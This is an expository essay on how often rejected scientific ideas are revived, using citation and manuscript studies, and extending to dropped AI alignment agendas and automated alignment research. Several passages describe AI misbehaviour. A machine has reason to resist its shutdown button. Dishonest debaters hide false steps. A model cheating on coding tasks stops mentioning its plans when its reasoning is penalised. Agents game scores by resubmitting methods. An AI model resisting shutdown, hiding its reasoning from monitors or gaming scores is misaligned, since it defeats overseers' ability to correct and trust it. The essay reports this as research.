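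Extending van Raan's formula to sleeps of 50 years or more is therefore risky. It predicts about 77 times fewer awakenings after 50 years than after ten, and his data can't be used to test that. The very long sleeps that Ke and colleagues found don't contradict the formula, because their score is higher for longer waits, so papers that waited a long time will be prominent at the top of their list however rare they are.

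### Why the studies seem to disagree

In *Better late than never?*, Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs (2003) also found very few cases of late recognition. They followed about 450,000 papers published in 1980 until the end of 2000, looking for papers with at most one citation in the first three years that went on to receive at least 50, and at least ten times the average for their journal. They found 60. When they instead looked for papers with at most two citations in the first five years, they found 16.

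*The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004) restates the first figure as "1.3 per 10,000 papers". The article describes a sleep of five years, but the 60 papers behind that rate come from the three-year rule. The five-year rule would give about 0.4 per 10,000.

The rates of 1.3 per 10,000 and one in 800 differ partly because they have different denominators. Glänzel and colleagues divided by all papers published in 1980, including those that succeeded at once. Van Raan and Winnink divided only by papers with a slow start. This is another form of the reference class problem. The second kind of rate is a better starting point for a scientist whose paper has received almost no attention for five years, since the paper has already missed its best chance of recognition.

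The rest of the difference depends largely on what counts as awake. van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, shows how much this matters. About 1.04 million physics papers received no more than one citation a year for ten years. The number that awoke over the next ten years depends on the citation rate required:

| Citations a year required, on average | At least 5 | At least 10 | At least 20 | At least 50 |
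|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that qualify | 389 | 41 | 7 | 0 |

An accurate count of how many of these papers awoke is 389 or zero, depending on the rule used. The first rule gives a rate of about 3.8 per 10,000, which is still low.

Short studies can also miss late recognition. Glänzel and colleagues stopped counting citations after 21 years. A study of that length would have missed all 15 of the highest-scoring papers in the Web of Science, which awoke at least 46 years after publication.

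A database can also make a successful paper look neglected. Glänzel and colleagues closely examined 15 of their 60 papers, one of which was about statistics for psychologists. It had few early citations in the Science Citation Index, but social scientists had cited it often since 1981, eventually more than 2,000 times. Slow recognition is also more common in some fields than others. About a third of the mathematics papers from 1980 had no citations by the end of 2000, compared with 13% of those in biomedical research.

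The paper with 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 citations in its first five years would have a beauty coefficient of 12, which Ke and colleagues would count as a mild case of delay. Glänzel and colleagues would reject it because it received three citations in its first three years. It would also fail van Raan and Winnink's rule for a five-year sleep because it averaged 2.6 citations a year.

The studies therefore differ less on the facts than on which delays deserve attention. Van Raan had already described a continuous range in 2004, and thought that weaker criteria would turn up between 100 and 1,000 Sleeping Beauties among the million or so papers published each year. Glänzel and Garfield found 60 cases in one year's papers, so "myth" is too strong a word, though they are right that the striking cases are rare.

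### What citations miss

Most of the famous ideas that specialists rejected would not show up as Sleeping Beauties, because van Raan's method measures neglect rather than rejection. A citation counts the same whether its author agrees with a paper or attacks it, so a claim that starts a fierce argument can look like an early success. Publications on polywater peaked while chemists were still arguing about it, and hundreds of scientists discussed cold fusion within months of the press conference, so the method would not classify either as a Sleeping Beauty.

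Other cases never entered the databases. Mendel published before 1900, and Waterston's main paper stayed unpublished in an archive for decades. Wegener developed his theory in a book, which a database of journal papers would not list as a publication.

The choice of papers also affects the results. The Web of Science held 35.2 million papers, but Ke and colleagues left out the 12.8 million that had no citations. Some were too recent to have been cited, and many of the others probably deserved no citations. But a paper that is never cited was either overlooked or correctly judged not to matter, and either way it belongs in the denominator. Including all 12.8 million would make the top 1% of cited papers the top 0.64% of all papers.

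A late burst of citations also doesn't make a claim true. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. Niels Bohr disputed their argument the same year, and most physicists sided with him. Ke and colleagues date the paper's awakening to 1994, when physicists were starting to use the linked particles it described for cryptography and computing. By then, experiments had counted strongly against the kind of complete theory Einstein wanted. The paper became hugely influential though its central claim was not vindicated. String theorists found Romans's paper useful, but no experiment has confirmed string theory.

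Ideas can also spread while the papers that introduced them receive few citations. Eugene Garfield proposed a citation index in a 1955 paper that was rarely cited for almost 50 years, until its citations increased around 2000. During most of that time, his company published the Science Citation Index, which grew out of the proposal and from which Glänzel and colleagues took their 450,000 papers. Librarians and scientists who used the index every week had no reason to cite Garfield's paper.

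### What happened to manuscripts that medical journals rejected

Journals' records of rejected manuscripts come closer to a list of rejected ideas, because editors compile them before anyone knows how the manuscripts will fare. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, obtained such records for 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, the Annals of Internal Medicine, the British Medical Journal and The Lancet.

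The three journals accepted 62 manuscripts and rejected 946. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected ones, or 80%. Siler and colleagues couldn't trace the remaining 189, which their authors had either abandoned or changed beyond recognition.

On average, the accepted papers received more citations than the rejected ones. Among the rejected papers, those that the journals had sent to outside reviewers were cited more than those that editors had turned down immediately (desk rejection). This suggests that editors and reviewers could tell good manuscripts from bad ones to some extent. But a paper in The Lancet attracts readers partly because it is in The Lancet, so some of the accepted papers' extra citations may have come from the journals themselves.

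The result that attracted most attention was that the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without outside review, as Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports. Siler and colleagues suggested that editors might be wary of unconventional work.

The three journals' rejection of all the top 14 papers is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they rejected almost everything. Of the manuscripts that eventually appeared in some journal, they had accepted only 62 and rejected 757. If editors had chosen those 62 at random, they would have published about one of the top 14 on average, with about a one-in-three chance of missing all of them. Editors also desk-rejected more than three-quarters of the manuscripts that the journals turned down. At that rate, about 11 of any 14 rejected papers would be desk-rejected,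 so the actual figure of 12 is unsurprising. The result gives no sign that editors could spot the most influential papers, but it doesn't show that they were biased against them.

Journals also often reject papers for reasons that have little to do with whether their claims are true. In *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014), Theodora Bloom, the BMJ's executive editor, explains that reviewers check whether researchers did the work properly and whether it supports their conclusions, while editors decide whether it will interest their readers. She says the BMJ looks for work that could affect clinical practice, not for papers that will collect citations. It could therefore reject a sound study of a laboratory technique without anyone thinking the study was wrong.

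Many of the 757 papers appeared in another journal, so they were never rejected in the sense that continental drift was. The 80% measures how often researchers managed to publish, not how likely a rejected claim is to be right.

### Other records of rejected papers

Larger studies differ on how well rejected papers do once published. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Mapping the flow of rejected manuscripts* (2012) describes a survey led by Vincent Calcagno, which found that 75% of authors had published in the first journal they tried. Papers that had first been rejected received significantly more citations, possibly because their authors improved them after reading the reviewers' comments.

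*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a study of ecology papers, suggests the opposite. It compares papers that one journal rejected with the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. For 93% of the rejecting journals, the rejected papers did worse, and on average they gained only about 40% as many citations. The two studies used different comparison groups, so both results could be right. But both include only papers that were eventually published, so neither provides evidence about manuscripts whose authors gave up.

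*Geographical disparities in navigating rejection in science drive disparities in its file drawer* (Teplitskiy, Chen and Rider, 2025) is a much larger study that includes those manuscripts. It tracks 126,000 manuscripts rejected by 62 Institute of Physics Publishing journals, and compares authors in Western countries with authors elsewhere whose manuscripts had received similar recommendations from reviewers. The Western authors were 5.9% more likely to publish in another journal, did so 25 days sooner, and revised their work less.

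Teplitskiy and colleagues think Western authors may know more about how to interpret a rejection and where to send the manuscript next. Their surveys of rejected authors didn't settle the question, but authors with more publishing experience or with Western co-authors fared better. If this explanation is right, some ideas disappear because their authors don't know how to pursue publication after a rejection. Later publication would then be an even poorer guide to whether a claim was worth keeping.

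### Starting from Nobel prizes

The Spanish researcher Juan Miguel Campanario collected cases in which scientists who later won Nobel prizes had met resistance from colleagues, editors or referees. He often relied on the laureates' own accounts. These cases are useful evidence that specialists can resist excellent work, including work that is now in textbooks.

But everyone in the collection won, so it has the same gap as other lists of vindications.

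Suppose 30 of 100 prize-winning discoveries began with a rejection, and journals rejected 100,000 other manuscripts over the same period. A rejected manuscript would have had about a 0.03% chance of leading to a prize, although 30% of the laureates could tell a story of rejection. These numbers are invented, but the two percentages would differ greatly in any field where rejected manuscripts far outnumber Nobel Prizes.

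Unlike Campanario, Siler and colleagues began with a full set of 1,008 medical manuscripts, so they were able to count the 189 they couldn't trace. But that set is too small to include many discoveries of the kind Campanario collected.

### Following abandoned ideas forward

None of these studies directly measures how often rejected ideas are revived or vindicated. The citation studies follow papers that few people noticed, and the manuscript studies follow papers that a particular journal rejected. Both groups include some papers whose claims specialists had judged wrong, but the researchers didn't separate these papers from the rest.

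Researchers could measure how often rejected ideas are revived by choosing a set of them and following every one for decades. The set could come from negative verdicts by review panels, such as the Department of Energy's 1989 report on cold fusion, or from hypotheses that review articles in a given year described as refuted.

Drugs that companies have stopped developing might be the easiest group to follow, because companies record when and why they abandoned each one. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as a return. Chemists made AZT in the 1960s as a possible cancer treatment and put it aside when it failed in mice. In the 1980s it became the first drug approved for HIV, but that didn't vindicate the claim that it would treat cancer. Counting such revivals as vindications would make abandoned claims look more reliable than they are. Companies also drop drugs because of cost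 or competition, so researchers would need to separate those from the drugs that failed.

The available rates, listed below, have different denominators and count different events, so averaging them would be meaningless. Alexander's estimate that about a third of celebrated stories fit the legend doesn't belong among them, because it is based on stories that people had already chosen to celebrate.

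| Source | Starting group | Event counted | Rate | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | 22.4 million papers with at least one citation | Degree of delay, with no cut-off | No single rate; the top 1% score above about 33 | 12.8 million papers with no citations |
| van Raan (2004) | About 1 million papers from 1988 | More than 20 citations in four years, after ten years of deep sleep | About 0.5 per 10,000 | Sleeps of more than ten years |
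| van Raan (2015) | 1.04 million physics papers with at most one citation a year for ten years | At least five citations a year for the next ten years | 3.8 per 10,000 | Later awakenings |
| van Raan and Winnink | 4.3 million medical papers with at most one citation a year for five years | At least five citations a year for the next five years | About 12 per 10,000 | Later awakenings |
| Glänzel and colleagues | About 450,000 papers from 1980 | At least 50 citations, and ten times the journal's average, after a slow first three years | 1.3 per 10,000 | Awakenings after 2000 |
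| Siler and colleagues | 946 manuscripts that three medical journals rejected | Publication in another journal | 80% | Whether the claims were true |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | 126,000 manuscripts that 62 journals rejected | Publication in another journal | 5.9% more likely for Western authors than for others | Whether the claims were true |
| Campanario | Discoveries that won Nobel prizes | Earlier resistance or rejection | None for rejected work | Rejected work that won no prize |

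## What became of dropped alignment research agendas

AI alignment researchers keep no register of the ideas they abandon, but their field is young and fairly small, and the consultancy Arb Research has surveyed it every year since 2023. Anyone can use these surveys to try, on a small scale, the follow-up that science as a whole lacks.

An *alignment agenda* is a named line of research on making AI systems behave as intended. Examples include trying to read a system's internal workings, proving theorems about ideal decision-makers, and training one AI system to criticise another. An agenda counts as *dropped* if its main group said it had stopped working on it, or if it produced no public work for two years. A group can drop an agenda without anyone having judged the idea wrong.

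### Following the agendas listed in 2023

The first survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), included any agenda its author had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* started from that list, moved agendas with no public output that year to a separate list, and put those known to be inactive in a "Graveyard".

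The count below is this reference's own and follows these rules:

- It starts with the 50 entries for particular lines of research in the first four parts of the 2023 survey. It omits headings that only group other entries or point elsewhere, and the fifth part, on laboratories that pursue many ideas at once.
- It matches entries by their aims and the people involved, because titles change.
- An agenda counts as renamed only if the main term for the research changed.
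- An agenda counts as stopped only if the later survey lists it as inactive.

| What the 2024 survey shows | Entries |
|---|---|
| Continued | 33 |
| Continued under a new name | 3 |
| Merged with another entry | 4 |
| No public output that year | 1 |
| Stopped | 1 |
| No clear match among agendas with public output | 8 |
| Resumed after stopping | 0 |

The zero in the last row was inevitable, because every agenda on the list was active in 2023.

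One of the three new names was "iterative alignment", which replaced "prosaic alignment" as the term for adjusting a model by correcting its output. The editors changed it because they thought a label should be acceptable to the people it covers. The only agenda listed as stopped was the Alignment of Complex Systems Group's work on how language models interact.

The eight unmatched entries are weight editing, imitation learning, concept extrapolation, performative prediction, a formal theory of disempowerment, methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, a project on sudden jumps in AI capabilities, and one researcher's study of how a particular algorithm learns. Several had only one or two people working on them, so a new job or the end of a grant could have been enough to remove them from the list. The editors may also have overlooked some. The 2024 survey left out a project by Steven Byrnes,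 who studies how the brain produces social instincts, and the editors added it after he pointed this out in a comment. On the day of publication, there would have been nine unmatched entries.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agenda ended or only its team did. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research, broke up in 2024. The survey includes the team's name in its graveyard but also lists the research as active. When a reader questioned this, one of the editors replied that the work was continuing elsewhere in OpenAI and in the wider field. The count therefore lists the agenda as "continued", though a stricter one would list it as "stopped".

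The third survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), can't be matched to the first in this way. According to its *Methodology* page, the editors split and merged many agendas, organised them more by type of solution than by leading personality, and considered the categories specific to that year. Shard theory and cyborgism, for example, have no headings among its active agendas. Researchers may have stopped working on them, or the editors may have filed the work under other headings. The number of links also rose from about 200 in 2023 to about 800 in 2025, partly because the editors searched more thoroughly.

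Because the 50 agendas have no reliable match to 2025, they have been followed for only one year, which is too short to identify any that were inactive for two. The surveys therefore can't be used to calculate how often alignment agendas are dropped or revived.

The count also has a survivorship bias, because agendas that ended before the first survey aren't among the 50. The 2023 survey put dead agendas in a separate appendix, but could include only those that someone still remembered. Its author also wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the previous five years, except for very broad themes. If he was right, a list from 2018 would have fared much worse than this one.

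### Agent foundations at MIRI

The 50 entries don't include *agent foundations*, perhaps the best-known dropped agenda, which is the mathematical study of how a machine should form beliefs, pursue goals and make decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, worked on it for much of the 2010s.

MIRI's researchers wanted a theory of rational choice that covered real machines before anyone built a very powerful one. Standard theories describe an agent that stands outside the world and can consider every possibility, but a real machine is part of the world, is much smaller than it, and may be able to rewrite its own program.

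One problem MIRI worked on was how to design a machine that would let people switch it off. Suppose a machine expects to score 10 points if it keeps working and 2 if someone presses its shutdown button. It then has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. In a 2015 paper, Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI considered giving the machine 8 extra points when someone presses the button, so that it scores 10 either way and has no reason to interfere.

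But the machine then has no reason to keep the button working either. If maintaining the button lowers the machine's score by even a tenth of a point, the machine does better to let it break. Raising the compensation to 9 points doesn't help, because the machine would then score 11 by being shut down and would have a reason to get the button pressed.

Researchers were still arguing about this in the comments on the 2023 survey. One reader worked through Koen Holtman's proposed solution and concluded that it either had the first flaw or gave the machine a reason to press its own button. Holtman disputed the second point. He also argued that engineers could protect the button physically, by making it hard for the machine to tamper with.

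MIRI did produce results. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The method needs far too much computing power to be practical, though, and nobody has turned MIRI's wider theory into a way of building safe AI systems.

In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. He said MIRI had become more doubtful that alignment research would produce results in time unless governments slowed AI development. The agent foundations team left later that year, and the 2024 survey listed the team's programme in its graveyard.

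No experiment had refuted agent foundations, which made few predictions that an experiment could refute. The main way its researchers could fail was by working too slowly, and MIRI said roughly that had happened. Outside critics argued that theories of ideal agents have little to do with neural networks trained on text, but MIRI didn't give that as its reason for dropping the agenda.

Some of the team continued to work on alignment elsewhere. The 2024 survey lists Sam Eisenstat under natural abstractions, a project on whether different minds tend to learn the same concepts. Alex Altair's small group, Dovetail, works on formal definitions of agency. Vanessa Kosoy continued developing a mathematical theory of learning agents that MIRI had helped fund.

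The 2025 survey, which covers the year to 30 November 2025, lists ten outputs under agent foundations. It lists another four on how a self-modifying system could keep its goals, an old MIRI problem. The surveys appear towards the end of the year, so there is no equivalent figure for 2026 yet. On the latest evidence, MIRI has dropped the agenda, but other researchers are still working on it.

### AI safety via debate

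*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems give competing answers to a question and take turns criticising each other's arguments. A human judge decides which system was more truthful and useful, and training rewards that system.

If one system in a debate gives a false answer, some step in its reasoning must be wrong, and its opponent can point to that step. The judge then has to check only that step, not the whole argument. Debate therefore depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones.

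Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require. A judge with limited time can check a proposed answer, such as a completed sudoku, to any problem in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is thought to be much larger and includes working out who would win many board games. But real debaters aren't perfect, and human judges make mistakes.

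In 2018, language models couldn't argue well enough for a realistic test, so the team had two programs argue about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, a third program, saw only the pixels that the debaters took turns revealing. With six pixels, it named the right digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were chosen at random.

OpenAI then used people as stand-in debaters and found a serious problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long that nobody could find the mistake. If one of 100 plausible steps is false, an honest opponent who doesn't know which one has a 1% chance of picking it at random. The judge can't reject every long argument either, because many true claims also need one.

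Staff moves probably slowed the work too. Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019, and Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested a simple form of debate in which readers saw one argument for each of two answers to a hard question about a text. The arguments didn't help readers choose the right answer.

Later tests gave better results. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let skilled human debaters reply to each other about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time, against 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for a wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, against 60% without help, and weaker language models acting as judges reached 76%, against 48%.

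Much of this benefit may come from giving the judge information. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Results on other tasks were mixed. That matters because debate is meant for questions that judges can't answer even when they have all the information.

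In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around the problem of long arguments. One system breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second system no longer has to find the false step, as long as its probabilities are accurate enough that its opponent can't exploit them. Their proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities can't change its conclusion much. Nobody knows how many important arguments meet that condition.

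Work on debate slowed at OpenAI, but it doesn't meet the definition of a dropped agenda because researchers elsewhere kept publishing on it. Irving now works on it at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the 2025 survey lists six outputs. Research has continued despite some discouraging tests, but nobody has shown that debate can keep a system honest when the system is far more capable than its judge.

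### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a method for reading a language model's internal features. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number can respond to several unrelated things, such as legal language and pictures of cats, so the list is hard to interpret directly.

A sparse autoencoder is a smaller neural network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations, the network produces an approximation:

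x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that ideally corresponds to one concept, and each f is zero or a positive number showing how strongly that concept is present. In a common version, training minimises:

error = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises using too many concepts. A larger λ usually gives a shorter description that loses more of the original information.

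In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used the method to extract millions of features from a Claude model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation. Many researchers hoped the method would also find features for deception or hidden goals.

A Google DeepMind team that had done much of this research reported disappointing results in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team compared how well sparse autoencoders and a linear probe detected harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe is a much simpler method that learns from labelled examples to take a weighted sum of the original activations.

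The linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request it hadn't seen in training. Individual autoencoder features did much worse. A combination of about 20 features worked well on familiar requests but less well on new kinds. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but thought they could still help people explore a model without knowing what to look for. The test was hard on the autoencoders because the researchers had plenty of the labelled examples that a linear probe needs, whereas nobody has a reliable set of labelled examples of a model secretly pursuing its own goals.

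An experiment Anthropic published the same month was closer to that situation. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, some with help from sparse autoencoders, although they also had other ways to find it.

Other groups kept using the method. The 2025 survey lists 44 outputs under sparse coding, more than under any other heading in its interpretability section. Like the count of polywater papers, this figure doesn't separate supporters from critics, and some of the work began before DeepMind's announcement. The survey lists only three outputs under Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), which describes the approach that DeepMind's Neel Nanda and others came to favour. They apply lightweight tools such as probes to specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole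 model.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. The team had made developing the method a lower priority but still thought others might find the tools useful. Sparse autoencoders therefore remain in use, though the hope that they would soon expose a model's hidden goals has weakened.

### Reasons for dropping an agenda

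These cases involve five different reasons for stopping or slowing down:

| Reason | Agent foundations at MIRI | Debate at OpenAI | Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative results | No, but progress was slow | Yes, long arguments could hide mistakes | Yes, they did worse than linear probes |
| Changed AI systems | Yes, rapid progress left less time | No | No |
| Lost staff or money | The team left after MIRI's change of strategy | Probably, as two of the proposers left | No |
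| A better alternative | Yes, MIRI preferred policy work | No | Yes, linear probes |
| A missing tool | No | Yes, until language models could argue well | No |

Only negative results are direct evidence against an idea, and their weight depends on what the researchers tested. DeepMind's result is strong evidence that linear probes are better at detecting harmful requests when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence about finding unknown features. An alternative may also be better for only one purpose. MIRI's move to policy work is almost no evidence about its mathematics.

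Lost staff and money are even weaker evidence about whether an idea is right. The graveyard in the 2024 survey contains more teams, institutions and people than ideas. It includes Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024 after a long administrative dispute with the university, and David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge. Krueger had moved to the Mila institute in Montreal, and the survey lists his group there as active. Someone who counted every entry as a failed idea would also be counting relocations like this one.

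Groups may also prefer to say that they ran out of time or money, which is less embarrassing than saying that their idea was poor. A lack of results can make it harder to raise money or keep staff. MIRI's critics could reasonably suspect that its pessimism about deadlines also reflected doubts about what its theory had achieved. DeepMind's account is easier to check because the team published the comparison that changed its mind.

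Changes in AI systems can make an agenda more or less useful. Around 2023, researchers at Anthropic were working on "externalised reasoning oversight", which aimed to make a model write out its reasoning in plain English so that people could check it. The 2024 survey found no public output from that agenda. Late that year, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length in words before answering, and other companies soon built similar models. The 2025 survey lists 17 outputs under "chain of thought monitoring", which is much the same idea.

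The original agenda also proposed penalising a model for dangerous-looking reasoning. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried something similar with a model that cheated on programming tasks. When they penalised it for writing about its plans to cheat, it often continued to cheat but stopped mentioning the plans. Many researchers now want to monitor a model's reasoning, as the agenda proposed, but warn against training the model on what the monitor finds. A follow-up that recorded the agenda simply as revived would miss an important negative result about penalising reasoning.

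## What historical revival rates imply for dropped alignment agendas

Nobody has measured how often dropped alignment agendas return, so any estimate has to rely on historical revival rates from other kinds of research. Which rates are useful depends on why researchers dropped the agenda.

| Reason for stopping | Closest historical record | What the record suggests | Main weakness of the comparison |
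|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive test failed | N-rays, polywater | Revival is very unlikely | Few alignment tests are that decisive |
| A tool was missing | Continental drift, neural networks | Revival is possible once the tool exists | Both cases are famous because they succeeded |
| Something else worked better | Phlogiston, atomic theory | It could go either way | The rival method may be better at only one task |
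| Staff or money ran out | Manuscripts whose authors gave up | Almost nothing about whether the idea is right | Nobody knows how many of those manuscripts were sound |
| AI systems changed | None | Nothing | Rocks and gases don't change when research moves on |

N-rays were never revived, because Robert Wood's test left no effect to explain. None of the three agendas in the previous section failed a test like that. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, for example, didn't show that the features other researchers had found were illusions.

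Agendas dropped for lack of a tool offer the most hope of revival, but survivorship bias is also worst in these cases. Few people will tell the story of an idea that waited decades for an instrument and then failed.

### How far the comparison holds

Stories about outsiders are of little help in judging dropped alignment agendas, because even the closest historical matches are loose. Neural networks and continental drift both took more than 40 years to win acceptance. Most alignment agendas are less than ten years old, so at that pace it would be too early to expect any vindications. There are also only a few dozen alignment agendas, and many came from people at leading laboratories.

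Many agendas are also methods, which people judge by their usefulness. Continental drift was true in 1912 whether or not geologists believed it, but a method for supervising language models can be useless with one generation of models and valuable with the next. Some methods involve a claim that could be vindicated, such as that debate lets a weak judge supervise a stronger system. For other methods, we may only be able to measure whether researchers revive them.

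Citation records are a better match than Wegener in this respect, since many of the most extreme Sleeping Beauty papers describe methods. But their low rates of late recognition can't be applied to agendas, because an agenda has a name, a team and often dozens of papers, so it is much harder to overlook than a single article. The historical cases can help people decide which dropped agendas to look at first, but they don't give a probability of revival.

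### How much could happen in five years

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dropped agenda has a 5% chance of revival over 30 years. If the chance is the same in every year, the probability of revival within t years is:

1 − 0.95^(t/30)

This gives a chance of about 0.85% over five years. If research ran ten times faster, five years would include 50 years of work at the old pace, and the chance would be about 8%.

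A constant revival rate is convenient but probably wrong. Interest in an abandoned idea may fade, and then revivals would come early or not at all. A revival that depends on a new tool can't happen until someone builds the tool. Faster research may also shorten only part of the wait, because experiments can depend on new chips, new data or a more capable model. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. All the numbers are invented, and the chance of revival over 30 years at the ordinary pace of research is 5% in every case.

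| Assumption | Chance of revival within five years |
|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.85% |
| The rate halves every five years | 2.6% |
| A necessary tool arrives after 20 years | 0% |
| Constant rate, all research ten times faster | 8.2% |
| Constant rate, but only half of the wait gets ten times shorter | 1.5% |

In the last case, 30 years of progress would still take 16.5 years, so making half the process ten times faster less than doubles the overall speed.

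These rates would be hard to check. If 50 dropped agendas each had a 0.85% chance of revival within five years, there would be a 65% chance of seeing no revivals in that time, so finding none wouldn't show that dropped agendas never come back.

### Whether retesting has become cheaper

Research could speed up if AI agents took over much of the work. Chen (not the author of the fusion experiment), Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

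The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic. For each behaviour, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

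share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, shares of 40% and 10% would give √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%, and a share of zero on either would give zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 people with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

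The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing a score and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method that might score higher by chance, and excluded those attempts.

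The main limit is that all ten behaviours already had good benchmarks. The blog version is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title sensibly restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The team didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

One part of this study comes close to retesting a dropped agenda. The team implemented each human idea as written, trained a model with it three times and scored the results. Someone could do the same with 30 abandoned training methods if there were a benchmark for the problem each was meant to solve.

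An earlier Anthropic study did return to an older problem. In 2023, OpenAI researchers asked how well a strong model could learn from a weaker model's imperfect labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels each method closed. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents closed 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

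Results on larger commercial models are mixed. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the score improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the score on that same audit.

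A retest on a small model can also make a workable approach look like a failure. Wen and colleagues report that approaches using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones.

### What a failed retest would mean

Estimates of the cost of reproducing published work vary widely. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, had four AI agents try to reproduce the main result of 100 machine learning papers. Each attempt cost $12.21 on average, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66. A Chinese press report, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), describes an audit in which a group called SAI put the median cost of fully reproducing a leading conference paper at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000.

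Much of the difference probably comes from what each team tried to repeat. Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest experiment that supported each paper's central claim, and left out any that needed more than 96 hours on a powerful graphics processor (about $200 at their prices). SAI tried to check whole papers. Retesting an agenda is therefore cheap only if a small experiment can provide evidence about its main idea.

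The agents in the cheaper study also failed most of the time. The best agent reproduced 41% of papers whose authors had released code, data and the trained model, but no agent reproduced more than 15% when it had to write the code itself. The team left out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of their cost, so these figures may understate what agents can do. Still, *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas, and the best fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks.

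If agents often fail to reproduce good work, a failure is weak evidence that the work was wrong. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) makes this point about its own agent, which failed on several papers even though the researchers were confident the results were sound. A single laboratory's failure to reproduce cold fusion was likewise weak evidence against it.

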